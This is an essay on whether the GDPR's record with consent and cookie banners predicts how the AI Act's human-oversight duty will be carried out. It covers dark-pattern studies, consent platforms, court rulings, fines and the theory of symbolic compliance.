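# Does the GDPR's experience with consent and transparency predict how the AI Act's human-oversight duty will be carried out?

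## Two open-ended duties and the case for comparing them

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union (EU)'s main law on the use of information about people. It has applied since 25 May 2018 to companies, public bodies and most other organisations that handle such information. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages.

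Both laws contain duties that set a goal but give little detail on how to reach it. Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a person's consent must ensure that it is freely given and based on clear information. Similarly, the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are those intended for uses the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products.

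Companies have had more than eight years to carry out the GDPR's consent duty. The usual result on European websites is a banner with an "accept" button and, behind it, a long notice that few visitors read. The AI Act's oversight duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so any account of how organisations will carry it out is a forecast, and the GDPR is an obvious precedent. How good a precedent it is depends partly on how the two laws are worded and partly on what companies do with vague rules, which scholars dispute.

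### Consent and transparency in the GDPR

An organisation may process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, which include a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the organisation's own "legitimate interests" and the person's consent. Article 4(11) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and requires the person to express it by a statement or a clear affirmative act.

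The IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority, describes these conditions as "rather strict" and advises organisations against treating consent as the default ground. Consent is freely given only if the person has a real choice. The IDPC's standard problem case is employment, where a worker who fears the consequences of refusing can seldom agree freely. An organisation also may not fold consent into its general terms, or make a service conditional on data that the service does not need. Consent must be specific to a stated purpose, which guards against "function creep", the gradual use of data for purposes nobody mentioned at the start. It is informed only if the person knows at least who wants the data and why. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as unambiguous consent.

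Article 7 adds duties for the organisation. A request for consent inside a longer document must be in plain language and stand apart from the rest. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The organisation must also be able to demonstrate that the person consented. This last duty had large effects because a company cannot record a person's state of mind directly. It can only store evidence of it, typically a click, with the time and the version of the text shown.

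Articles 12 to 14 govern transparency. Organisations must inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". Article 13 lists, in twelve lettered points, what an organisation must tell people when it collects data from them directly. The points include the organisation's identity, its purposes and legal ground, the recipients of the data, any transfer outside the EU, the storage period, the person's rights, and the existence of certain automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 14 has a similar list for data obtained elsewhere, and adds the source. Covering every point makes a notice long, but shortening it risks leaving out something required. Because the regulation sets no word limit, reading test or minimum share of readers who must understand the text, a lawyer can spot an omission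 much more easily than a notice nobody can follow.

Cookie banners stem from a law older than the GDPR, although neither law mentions them. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to recognise the device later. Article 5(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), usually known as the ePrivacy Directive and amended on this point in 2009, requires a website to get the user's consent before it stores information on a device or reads information already there. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal data. It has two exceptions: storage solely to transmit a communication, and storage that is "strictly necessary" for a service the user has explicitly requested. These exceptions cover a shopping basket but not an advertising tracker. The directive takes its meaning of consent from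 general data protection law, so when the GDPR replaced the 1995 data protection directive, its stricter conditions came to apply to cookies too.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. Article 3 defines both terms, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the latest changes marked. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and a bank that scores loan applicants with it is a deployer. The bank employee who watches the system or reviews its scores is the overseer.

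Human oversight is the subject of Article 14, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. It has five paragraphs.

Under the core duty in paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them "effectively" for as long as they are in use. The purpose, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most where these risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Overseers will therefore often face errors that the other safeguards have missed.

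Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider may use "either one or both" of two types of measure: those it builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. A bank's scoring system might therefore hold back doubtful cases until someone has looked at them, or come with an instruction that the bank's staff should do so.

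Paragraph 4 turns to the overseers. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
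- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 is much more concrete. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is deemed disproportionate. Those fields probably account for much of the use.

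The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers their own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers can still decide how to organise their staff and resources to carry out the provider's measures. For example, a bank could point to a trained reviewer with the necessary authority whether that person handles fifty applications a day or five thousand.

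Several terms in these articles leave nearly everything open to interpretation. The whole duty depends on the word "effectively", yet the Act sets no figure for the share of errors an overseer should catch, the time a case should take or the caseload one person can handle. "As appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities, so a provider can argue that its system needs less of any of them. "Remain aware" requires knowledge but not action, so an overseer who understands automation bias and still approves every output would arguably satisfy those words, though hardly paragraph 1. Other requirements are easy to check. An auditor can find a stop button, count two signatures or confirm that six months of logs exist.

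Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect that difference to shape how auditors test for compliance. They describe a range of methods from checklists to empirical tests. A typical checklist item would record that the overseer has learned about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, or that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them. Such tests measure whether oversight works, which is the aim of the law, but they are expensive and require people trained in psychology or the study of human-computer interaction, and a result from a hospital may not hold in a bank. Checklists are cheap but can pass oversight that does not work. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually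 any implementation could be considered compliant", because an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. This is a position paper and reports no experiment, but the worry follows closely from the text of the law.

### When the duty applies, and the role of standards

Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) (the AI omnibus), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. The stated reasons were that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were late. Neither article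 appears among the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so their wording is unchanged.

These dates come with a generous transition rule. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Once one copy has been sold, later copies of the same type and model are treated the same way. A credit-scoring product first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years outside the oversight duty, provided its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council also softened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge of AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular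 level. Article 26's stricter requirement for competent overseers still applies, so deployers will have to work out how much more than general training it requires.

Most providers will probably rely on harmonised standards rather than interpret "effectively" for themselves. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators have since 1985 confined product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to these standards. For the AI Act, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including human oversight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the procedure. A joint committee of the two bodies, with experts from industry, academia and civil society, writes the text. Commission officials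 observe the meetings but do not draft. Once the two bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether it matches the law, and cites it if it does.

Citation gives a standard a legal effect known as the presumption of conformity. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40*, authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system built to a cited standard meets the Act's requirements, though only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Commission explains that public authorities then have the burden of disproving conformity. Following a standard is voluntary, but under Article 17 a provider that does not apply it in full must document what it did instead, which is usually harder than following the standard. If suitable standards do not appear, the Commission can under certain conditions write its own "common specifications", according to the European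 Commission's *Article 41*.

For consent under the GDPR, by contrast, the company must be able to prove that it complied, and no technical standard shifts that burden to the regulator. The AI Act's oversight standard, which is still a draft, will settle much of what "effective" means in practice. But the presumption in Article 40(1) leaves a gap for deployers. It attaches to the system and to the section of the Act that contains Article 14, while the deployer's duties are in Article 26, in the next section. So a bank that buys a conforming system gains no presumption under that paragraph that its own reviewers are competent or that it has enough of them. The AI omnibus instructs the Commission to request further standards that combine both sections with existing product laws, and these may narrow the gap for AI in regulated products.

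### Legal endogeneity and symbolic compliance

The argument that human oversight will become a formality like the cookie banner draws on a theory from the sociology of law. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it from the history of American employment discrimination law, first in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and then in full in *Working Law* (2016). In the process she called legal endogeneity, the organisations that a law regulates come to define what it means in practice, so the law is partly a product of the field it was supposed to change.

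The process starts with a vague rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited American employers from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics, but it did not define discrimination or list what employers should do to avoid it. Personnel managers and employment lawyers took on the job of translating the prohibition into daily practice, and they had their own reasons to describe the legal danger as large and their remedies as the answer.

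Their translation produced written anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. Edelman (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how such structures spread among employers. These structures were easy to copy and to show to outsiders, but they had little effect on managers' hiring and promotion decisions.

In the final stage, acceptance, judges began to treat the presence of a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly. In two harassment cases in 1998, the US Supreme Court allowed employers a defence that rests partly on having a complaints procedure that the employee unreasonably failed to use. The defence is unavailable if the harassment ended in dismissal or a similar measure. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the wider pattern in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965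 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to such policies and procedures, often without examining whether they worked.

When an organisation meets its legal duty with visible forms that do not achieve the law's purpose, the outcome is usually called symbolic compliance. Edelman argued that once a form becomes the accepted sign of compliance, its acceptance no longer depends on whether it works, and organisations lose much of their reason to find out. Edelman did not hold that every form is ineffective, and some grievance procedures do settle grievances.

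Ari Waldman, an American law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Waldman's translators are privacy officers, outside lawyers and, more than in Edelman's account, software vendors. A vendor's engineers decide what a law such as the GDPR requires and build that interpretation into a product. Every customer adopts the interpretation along with the software, often without a lawyer having looked at it. The artefacts are privacy policies, impact assessments, training records and consent logs. According to Waldman, regulators and courts tend to accept this paperwork as proof that a company protects privacy.

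If Article 14 followed the same sequence, a standards committee, consultants and software vendors would translate the vague word "effectively" into a stop button, a training certificate for the overseer and a log showing that a human confirmed each decision. Authorities would then inspect these items. Some of the translators are the same people who translated the GDPR's rules. The IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers, has already advised its readers on Article 14 in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, which observes that approaches will vary with the type of system and with people's views of what oversight means.

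The theory fits the AI Act better than the GDPR in one respect, because the presumption of conformity makes acceptance a legal rule before anyone has watched an overseer at work. It fits less well in another, because the Commission has to check the translation before it takes effect, and the employers Edelman studied faced no such check. The evidence is also indirect, since neither Edelman nor Waldman examined European product regulation. Edelman studied American judges and employers, and Waldman relied largely on interviews and industry material.

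### The case for open rules

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two other Berkeley scholars, took a more hopeful view of corporate privacy work in the article *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and the book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed privacy officers at large companies in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom, and found that detailed rules were not associated with the most serious practice. In Germany and the United States, senior officers took part in product decisions and had staff inside the business units. In France and Spain, where the work then centered more on formal requirements and filings with the regulator, officers tended to have less influence and more paperwork.

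Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this to how firms respond to uncertainty. A company can give a list of required steps to a clerk, but if it cannot know what a regulator will object to next year, it needs someone with the expertise to anticipate it, and that person gains influence over decisions. An open-ended duty has this effect only under outside pressure. In the countries where it worked, they point to active regulators, laws that force companies to disclose data breaches, and a profession whose members shared what they learned. If they are right, the vagueness of a duty of effective oversight could help the people responsible for AI inside a bank or a hospital argue for more time per case and better tools.

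The main weakness of this research is that the two scholars sought out officers with a reputation as leaders in the field, and those officers were describing their own companies. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman also interviewed engineers and designers, and reported that the officers' ambitions seldom reached the people who built the products. Both findings can be true, because a company may have a thoughtful privacy officer and a sign-up page that reflects nothing the officer believes. But the public deals with the banner and the sign-up page, not the officer, so Waldman's evidence is closer to the outcome that matters for a forecast.

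Vagueness alone cannot settle the dispute, because both accounts begin with a vague rule. They differ on whether someone outside the organisation can distinguish formal compliance from substantive compliance and penalises the organisation when its compliance is only formal. A detailed oversight standard would not be a sure remedy on either account. Edelman's theory would treat the standard as another interpretation of the duty by interested parties, and Bamberger and Mulligan's would predict that a list of steps returns the work to clerical staff.

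Consent and oversight are worth comparing because both duties depend on what happens in a person's mind. Informed agreement and critical attention leave no direct trace, so organisations must show compliance through a substitute such as a click or a log entry. The duties also differ in ways that could undermine the comparison. An overseer works for the deployer and decides about somebody else's loan or job, while website visitors decide about their own data. Most people will also never see a human overseer, although they see consent requests many times a day.

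Four questions, put to each GDPR case and then to the oversight duty, help to tell which account fits:

1. **Who translated the rule?** It may have been a regulator, a standards committee, a trade association or a vendor with a product to sell. Edelman's and Waldman's theory expects the translator's interests to show in the result.
2. **Who gained if an organisation met the rule only in form?** A publisher earns more from advertising when visitors click "accept" without reading. A deployer saves wages when its overseers approve outputs without much thought.
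3. **Who could see the failure?** Anyone can photograph a misleading banner. An overseer's inattention takes place inside an office, and the rejected applicant usually learns only the decision.
4. **What corrected it?** Candidates include fines, court rulings, complaints by campaign groups, and changes to the law or the software. Where a correction did come, it matters whether it changed what people actually did or produced a new form to fill in.

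## Cookie banners: how the consent standard became an interface

Cookie notices were already common in Europe when the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018, *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*) visited the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, twelve times between December 2017 and October 2018. The share of sites displaying a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January 2018 to 62.1% by the end of May, and by only about one more percentage point over the following months.

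Tracking changed much less than the notices did. Its overall amount stayed about the same, although 147 sites stopped using tracking software and 37 began to ask for explicit consent before activating it. But many trackers and advertisements load only after consent, so a program that visits websites without accepting anything gives researchers a biased picture, according to *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021).

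Most cookie notices in that first summer gave visitors no choice. Utz, Degeling and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,000 notices from August 2018 in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). Of these, 27.8% merely announced that the site used cookies, and 68.0% had only a confirmation button such as "OK". Another 3.2% showed "accept" and "decline" side by side, and the remaining 1% listed categories of cookies to choose from. Yet 92.3% linked to a privacy policy. Edelman's account would predict this preference for visible forms of compliance.

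### How a consent management platform works

Making a cookie banner lawful takes some expertise. *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* (Toth, Bielova and Roca, 2022) cites 22 legal and technical requirements for valid consent on the web. The website's owner is responsible for meeting all of them, even when outside software collects the consent, and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Many owners therefore use a consent management platform, which is software that shows the banner and records the answer, usually supplied by a vendor. The services that Toth and colleagues examined in 2021 ranged from free to $1,000 a year. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) studied a sample of 11,364 European websites and detected a platform on 11.6% in 2018 and on 40.3% in 2024.

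The owner pastes a few lines of the vendor's code into the site. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens when a visitor arrives. The platform looks up the visitor's IP address, which gives a rough location, and checks the browser for an earlier answer. If it finds none, or the answer has expired, it displays the notice. The first page usually has a short explanation, a button to accept everything and sometimes one to reject everything. A second page lists purposes such as marketing or personalisation, each with its own switch, and a third lists the companies that would receive the data. Not every site uses all three pages.

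When the visitor answers, the platform stores a record in the browser. In the format that much of the advertising industry uses, the record contains the date, a number identifying the platform, and lists of the purposes and companies the visitor accepted. The platform also passes the answer to the site's other software, including the servers that choose advertisements, which should act on it. Because the record is in the browser, people who clear their cookies to avoid tracking may also delete their refusals and see the same banners again.

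A platform cannot enforce every answer to a cookie banner on its own, because browsers, for security reasons, stop one website from reading or deleting another's cookies. As Degeling and colleagues point out, opting out of another company's cookies therefore requires that company to cooperate.

Website owners can usually change a banner's wording, colours and buttons, but they start from the vendor's settings. Toth and colleagues tested these settings by installing ten services from five vendors on empty websites. In six, the "accept" button stood out more than the "reject" button, and another showed no "reject" button by default. Only one gave the two buttons the same font, colour and size on the first page, and its second page had "allow all" at the top and "reject all" at the bottom. Quantcast's free service came with a list of 751 companies that could receive data, and owners who wanted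 a shorter list had to remove companies by hand.

Some of the settings on offer were also plainly unlawful. Nouwens and colleagues found that popular installation tools let a website owner treat continued browsing as consent, even after the owner had told the platform to check for visitors from the EU. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on internet privacy laws, 38% of platforms in one count supported only designs that steer users.

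### Steering visitors towards "accept"

Complaints about cookie banners often combine three failures. The design can steer visitors, repeated requests can tire them, and the software can fail to apply their answer. These need different remedies, since a rule about buttons does not reduce the number of requests or fix software that doesn't apply a refusal. Researchers sometimes combine the failures too. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) classes a "reject" button that does nothing as a dark pattern, the usual term for an interface design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. But a visitor who clicks "reject" has resisted any steering, and the fault is that the software doesn't apply the refusal.

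*Cookiescanner* (2023) sets out a common classification of dark patterns into five kinds: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. On a banner, obstruction typically means that visitors must go through an extra page to refuse, and interface interference means a bright "accept" button beside a pale link to the settings. For *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues manually examined 300 consent notices on news websites. They found dark patterns on 297, according to the systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). *Cookiescanner* reports obstruction in 43% of the notices and interface interference in 45.3%. News sites depend heavily on advertising, which may explain why dark patterns were so common. In Utz and colleagues' broader sample, 57.4% of notices steered visitors towards accepting.

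These counts measure how common the designs were, but only an experiment can show whether the designs change what people choose. Utz and colleagues ran three experiments on a German shopping website between November 2018 and March 2019, with 82,890 visitors. Their software showed different notices in rotation and logged the clicks. Visitors responded to the notices during ordinary browsing and were invited to a survey only afterwards.

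The first experiment varied the position of the notice. When it was in the bottom left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar across the top of the screen. The corner notice probably got more responses because it covered text that people wanted to read.

For the second experiment, Utz and colleagues compared nine combinations of choices and nudges, each with about 4,000 visitors. On phones, 50.8% of visitors clicked a lone "accept" option when it was a button in a contrasting colour, and 39.2% when it was a plain text link. Ticking boxes in advance had a far larger effect. Among visitors who submitted a decision on a list of cookie categories, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Because one shop's visitors may be unusual, the researchers compared these rates with data from the vendor Cookiebot.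 In that data, which covered about 2,000 websites and three million decisions, the rates were 98.84% and 5.59%.

In the third experiment, which tested wording, visitors were slightly more likely to respond when the notice mentioned "cookies" instead of "your data". A link to the privacy policy made no significant difference, and legal information mattered much less than layout.

Manipulative design does not seem to be the only reason people accept cookies. When visitors saw equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons, more of them accepted than declined, and more accepted than when a plain "accept" link was the only option. Some people evidently do not mind cookies, or do not mind them enough to look for the other button.

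Nouwens and colleagues added a wider survey and a second experiment. For the survey, in September 2019, they collected the banner designs of the five leading consent platforms from 680 of the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. They applied three minimum tests: consent had to require a clear act, refusing had to take no more clicks than accepting, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three. Of the 680 sites, 50.1% had no "reject all" button anywhere in the banner, 56.2% had pre-ticked boxes, and 32.5% counted actions such as scrolling, or simply visiting the site, as consent. The tests were lenient, since they ignored colour, size and the quality of the information.

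For the experiment, 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that displayed consent notices on the websites they visited in daily life. Each person answered 32 notices over four days to three weeks. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting the detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93.1% of cases participants never went beyond the first page, so they rarely saw a refusal option placed on the second. A box that blocked the website produced the same rate of consent as a strip that did not, although people ignored the strip more often.

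These participants were mostly students and graduates, and few had much experience of European banners, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a more general caution that many banner experiments have small samples and participants who click "accept" from habit. Sample size is a concern for the American experiment but hardly for the German one. Habit could affect the size of the differences between designs, but it cannot easily explain why there are differences, because the German visitors saw the designs in rotation and the Americans each saw all of them. The evidence that design changes consent is therefore strong.

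### One visitor, three banners

Suppose someone follows a search result to the German shop and sees a notice that the site uses cookies to analyse visits, embed videos and social media, and personalise advertisements. The legal text is the same in all three designs below, and only the controls differ. The rates come from the second experiment by Utz and colleagues.

| Controls on the banner | Phone visitors who accept everything | Desktop visitors who accept everything |
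|---|---|---|
| One highlighted "accept" button | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Cookie categories, all ticked in advance | about 30% | about 10% |
| The same categories, none ticked | under 0.1% | none |

Of 1,000 such visitors on phones, about 508 would consent under the first design, about 300 under the second and at most one under the third. The middle row is so far below the 83.55% among people who submitted a decision because these are shares of everyone who loaded the page, including the many who ignored the notice or left within seconds.

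None of these rates measures how many visitors want tracking. A visitor who clicks "submit" without looking refuses tracking if the boxes are empty and accepts it if they are pre-ticked. Between 1% and 4% of visitors ticked at least one empty box, so a few were paying attention. The GDPR rules out pre-ticked boxes, so a careless click should count as a refusal. A lone "accept" button also fails, because it offers no way to refuse. Of the three designs, only the one with empty boxes avoids both problems. But with any of them, the site's owner gets a record of consent to show an auditor whenever a visitor accepts.

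### Refusals that the software ignored

A banner may look fair and still record the wrong choice. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) compared what visitors chose with what the platform stored. In September 2019, the study's program identified 1,426 websites, nearly all with European addresses, whose banners used the advertising industry's shared format. Because the format is public, the program could request the stored choice in the same way as an advertiser on the page. On 141 of the sites (9.9%), the record contained consent before anyone had clicked.

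Other tests had to be done by hand. A researcher visited 560 of the sites, all with banners in French, Italian or English, and found no way to refuse on 38. On the 508 working banners that did allow refusal, the researcher rejected everything and the program read the record again. The record showed consent to all five of the industry's standard purposes in 27 cases (5.3%), and to between one and four purposes in another 34. Matte and colleagues did not count the 34, because a site might claim a different legal ground for some purposes. A colleague repeated a sample of the refusals without knowing the first result, and where the two disagreed, the team kept the result more favourable to the website.

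The study's best-known figure, that 54% of the 560 sites had at least one suspected violation, is weak evidence that sites ignored refusals, because it mostly reflects pre-ticked boxes, found on 236 sites. The 5.3% is the relevant figure, but it covers only the stored record, and an advertiser can receive a correct refusal and track the visitor anyway. Matte and colleagues observed that requests to tracking companies increased after a refusal as well as after an acceptance. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues, whose results Utz and colleagues summarise, tried to opt out of tracking by hand on 2,000 websites, and only 2.5% of the sites removed any cookies. Only a minority of the banners that allowed refusal stored a false record, but refusals that failed to stop tracking were probably much more common.

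### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the habit of clicking through consent requests without reading them because there are so many. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 76% said that cookie banners annoyed them. That figure does not measure consent fatigue, because an annoyed person may still read the notice.

Utz and colleagues asked 61 visitors who had clicked on a notice why they did so, allowing several answers. Forty-four said the notice was distracting them from the website, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit, and 11 wanted to protect their privacy. In the American experiment, four of the 40 participants accepted every time and described a general apathy about privacy. Others, whose choices did not match their ideal settings, blamed the design of the notices, and some of them mentioned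 how often the notices appeared. Both groups were small, and the German respondents had chosen to take part in a survey about cookie notices, which few people tired of such notices would do.

Neither experiment isolated the effect of repetition, which would require showing people the same banner after different numbers of earlier requests and checking whether they read less or accept more. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for much careless clicking, and many people report it, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for steering.

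Honest banners would remove some of the irritation, because visitors would no longer have to search through hidden pages to refuse. Sites would also gain less from fatigue, since a tired visitor could click "reject" as quickly as "accept". But visitors would face just as many requests, and the timings in the German study suggest that answering them would take no less effort. The median visitor needed four seconds to answer a two-button notice, whether or not "accept" was highlighted, and seven or eight seconds to answer one with detailed choices. At twenty notices a day, four seconds each adds up to 80 seconds, which is only a nuisance. Reading would take far longer. On the British sites that described the companies receiving data, the descriptions alone would have taken an average of 32 minutes per site to read.

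Bad banners on other sites also affect how people respond to an honest one, and the honest site's owner cannot easily undo this. When Utz and colleagues asked people what would happen if they clicked "decline", 28 of 94 expected to lose access to the website. Nouwens and colleagues took their participants' comments as evidence against asking for consent site by site, however fair the design, and suggested legally binding browser settings instead. Much of the fatigue would probably remain even if every banner were honest.

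### Who shaped the banners, and who could object

For the most part, vendors and the advertising industry turned the consent standard into banners, while national regulators in 2019 were still publishing guidance that differed from country to country. This is close to Waldman's account of software vendors. But site owners still had some control over their banners. Nouwens and colleagues found at least a few minimally compliant banners from four of the five platforms. When banners later improved, Dimova and colleagues saw similar progress on sites with and without a platform, and concluded that owners under legal pressure had driven it. Waldman's theory therefore explains the origin of the early designs better than the later changes to them.

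The owners gained advertising income from merely formal compliance, and the vendors gained by promising them more consent. Toth and colleagues found that the vendor Crownpeak advertised its own product as "Made for Marketers" and labelled competitors' products as made for compliance or privacy. Another vendor, CookiePro, offered to "maximize opt-in" and sold a tool for showing two banners to different visitors and comparing the consent rates. An owner could use it to run much the same experiment that Utz and colleagues ran, then keep the banner that collected more consent. Toth and colleagues call the vendors' position a conflict of interest, because a vendor that promises more consent is also supposed to keep the owner within the law.

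Some failures were easier for outsiders to detect and challenge than others. Anyone could see that a banner had no "reject" button, and a program could count thousands of such banners. Visitors could not see a false consent record, although Matte and colleagues published a browser extension that reveals it. Campaigners could act on such findings. In December 2019 the privacy group noyb complained to the French regulator about "fake consent" on the websites of CDiscount, Allociné and Vanity Fair, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, cited the study by Matte and colleagues in its report of the complaints. Fatigue is harder to challenge because it builds up over hundreds of websites, each of which may have a lawful banner, so there is no single company to complain about.

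The British survey and the study of ignored refusals both took place in September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR began to apply, when little had been done to correct the banners. Fines and rulings later led many more sites to add a "reject" button. But Dimova and colleagues also detected banners on nearly two-thirds more of their sites in 2024 than in 2018, so visitors had more banners to answer.

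## Cookie banners after fines and court rulings

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled against pre-ticked boxes on 1 October 2019, weeks after Nouwens and colleagues had found them on more than half of the British sites they surveyed. The case, Planet49, is named after a German company that ran an online lottery in 2013. The lottery's entry form had a pre-ticked box that let an analytics service set cookies and track the entrant's browsing for advertising. A federation of consumer groups sued, and Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what consent required.

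The judges ruled that consent requires active behaviour. When a box is pre-ticked, nobody can tell whether a person who left it ticked agreed with the text or never saw it. A site must also tell visitors how long its cookies last and whether other companies can read them. The judges did not decide whether a company may make entry conditional on consent to advertising, because the German court had not asked.

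The GDPR's preamble already listed pre-ticked boxes as invalid consent, so the ruling added little to the law, but it left website owners without an argument for keeping them. Whether owners removed the boxes depended on whether anyone checked.

### Complaints by the hundred

In May 2021, the Vienna-based group noyb began scanning websites on a large scale for unlawful features in their cookie banners. It sent each owner a warning with a draft complaint attached and allowed a month to fix the banner before the complaint went to a regulator. Its chairman, Max Schrems, blamed the public's dislike of banners on "crazy deceptive designs" rather than the GDPR, the German broadcaster DW reported.

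The first batch of noyb's campaign covered 516 websites. noyb (2021) reported that owners corrected 42% of the violations within 30 days. But 82% of the companies still broke the law in at least one respect, and noyb filed 422 complaints with ten authorities. Dimova and colleagues give the 42% as a share of websites, which makes the campaign look more successful than it was.

In noyb's breakdown, which Donestech reposted, 68% of the companies with pre-ticked boxes removed them, while 42% of those without a "reject" option added one. The Planet49 ruling against pre-ticked boxes may explain the difference, since no court had yet ruled as clearly on "reject" buttons. Site owners may also have had a financial reason. Pre-ticked boxes were often on a second page that few visitors opened, so removing them probably reduced consent less than adding a "reject" button to the first page would have.

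The second round went worse. By August 2022, according to noyb, website owners had corrected only 24% of the violations within a 60-day grace period, and the group filed 226 complaints with 18 authorities. Some ended quickly. In one of noyb's case files, the group withdrew its complaint of 9 August 2022 after six months because the owner had fixed the banner. In another file from the same round, the parties were still sending submissions to a German court in September 2025 and disputing whether an Austrian judgment in a very similar case was relevant.

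### The French fines

On 31 December 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors to google.fr, YouTube and Facebook could accept all cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Each company had three months to correct this or pay a further €100,000 for each day of delay. The CNIL could act alone because it applied the French version of the ePrivacy rules. Under the GDPR, the Irish authority would have led the case because both companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

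Google then changed its banner across the EU, and many smaller French sites changed theirs too. Dimova and colleagues found 16.08% more French websites with a "reject" option in March 2022, and another 21.69% by September. They saw no similar increase after the CNIL published its cookie recommendation in January 2020, or after the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. Many French site owners had known for some time what the regulator wanted but acted only after it had penalized someone.

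Across 23 countries, the share of banners with a "reject" option correlated more strongly with whether the national authority had published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of cases it had handled (r = 0.42). Denmark, with 15 cases and no fines on record, had the highest share in September 2024 (60.61%), while France, with €645 million in fines, reached 41.98%. The correlations don't control for other differences between countries, such as how much the public cares about privacy. Still, the Danish figure makes it hard to argue that only large fines work.

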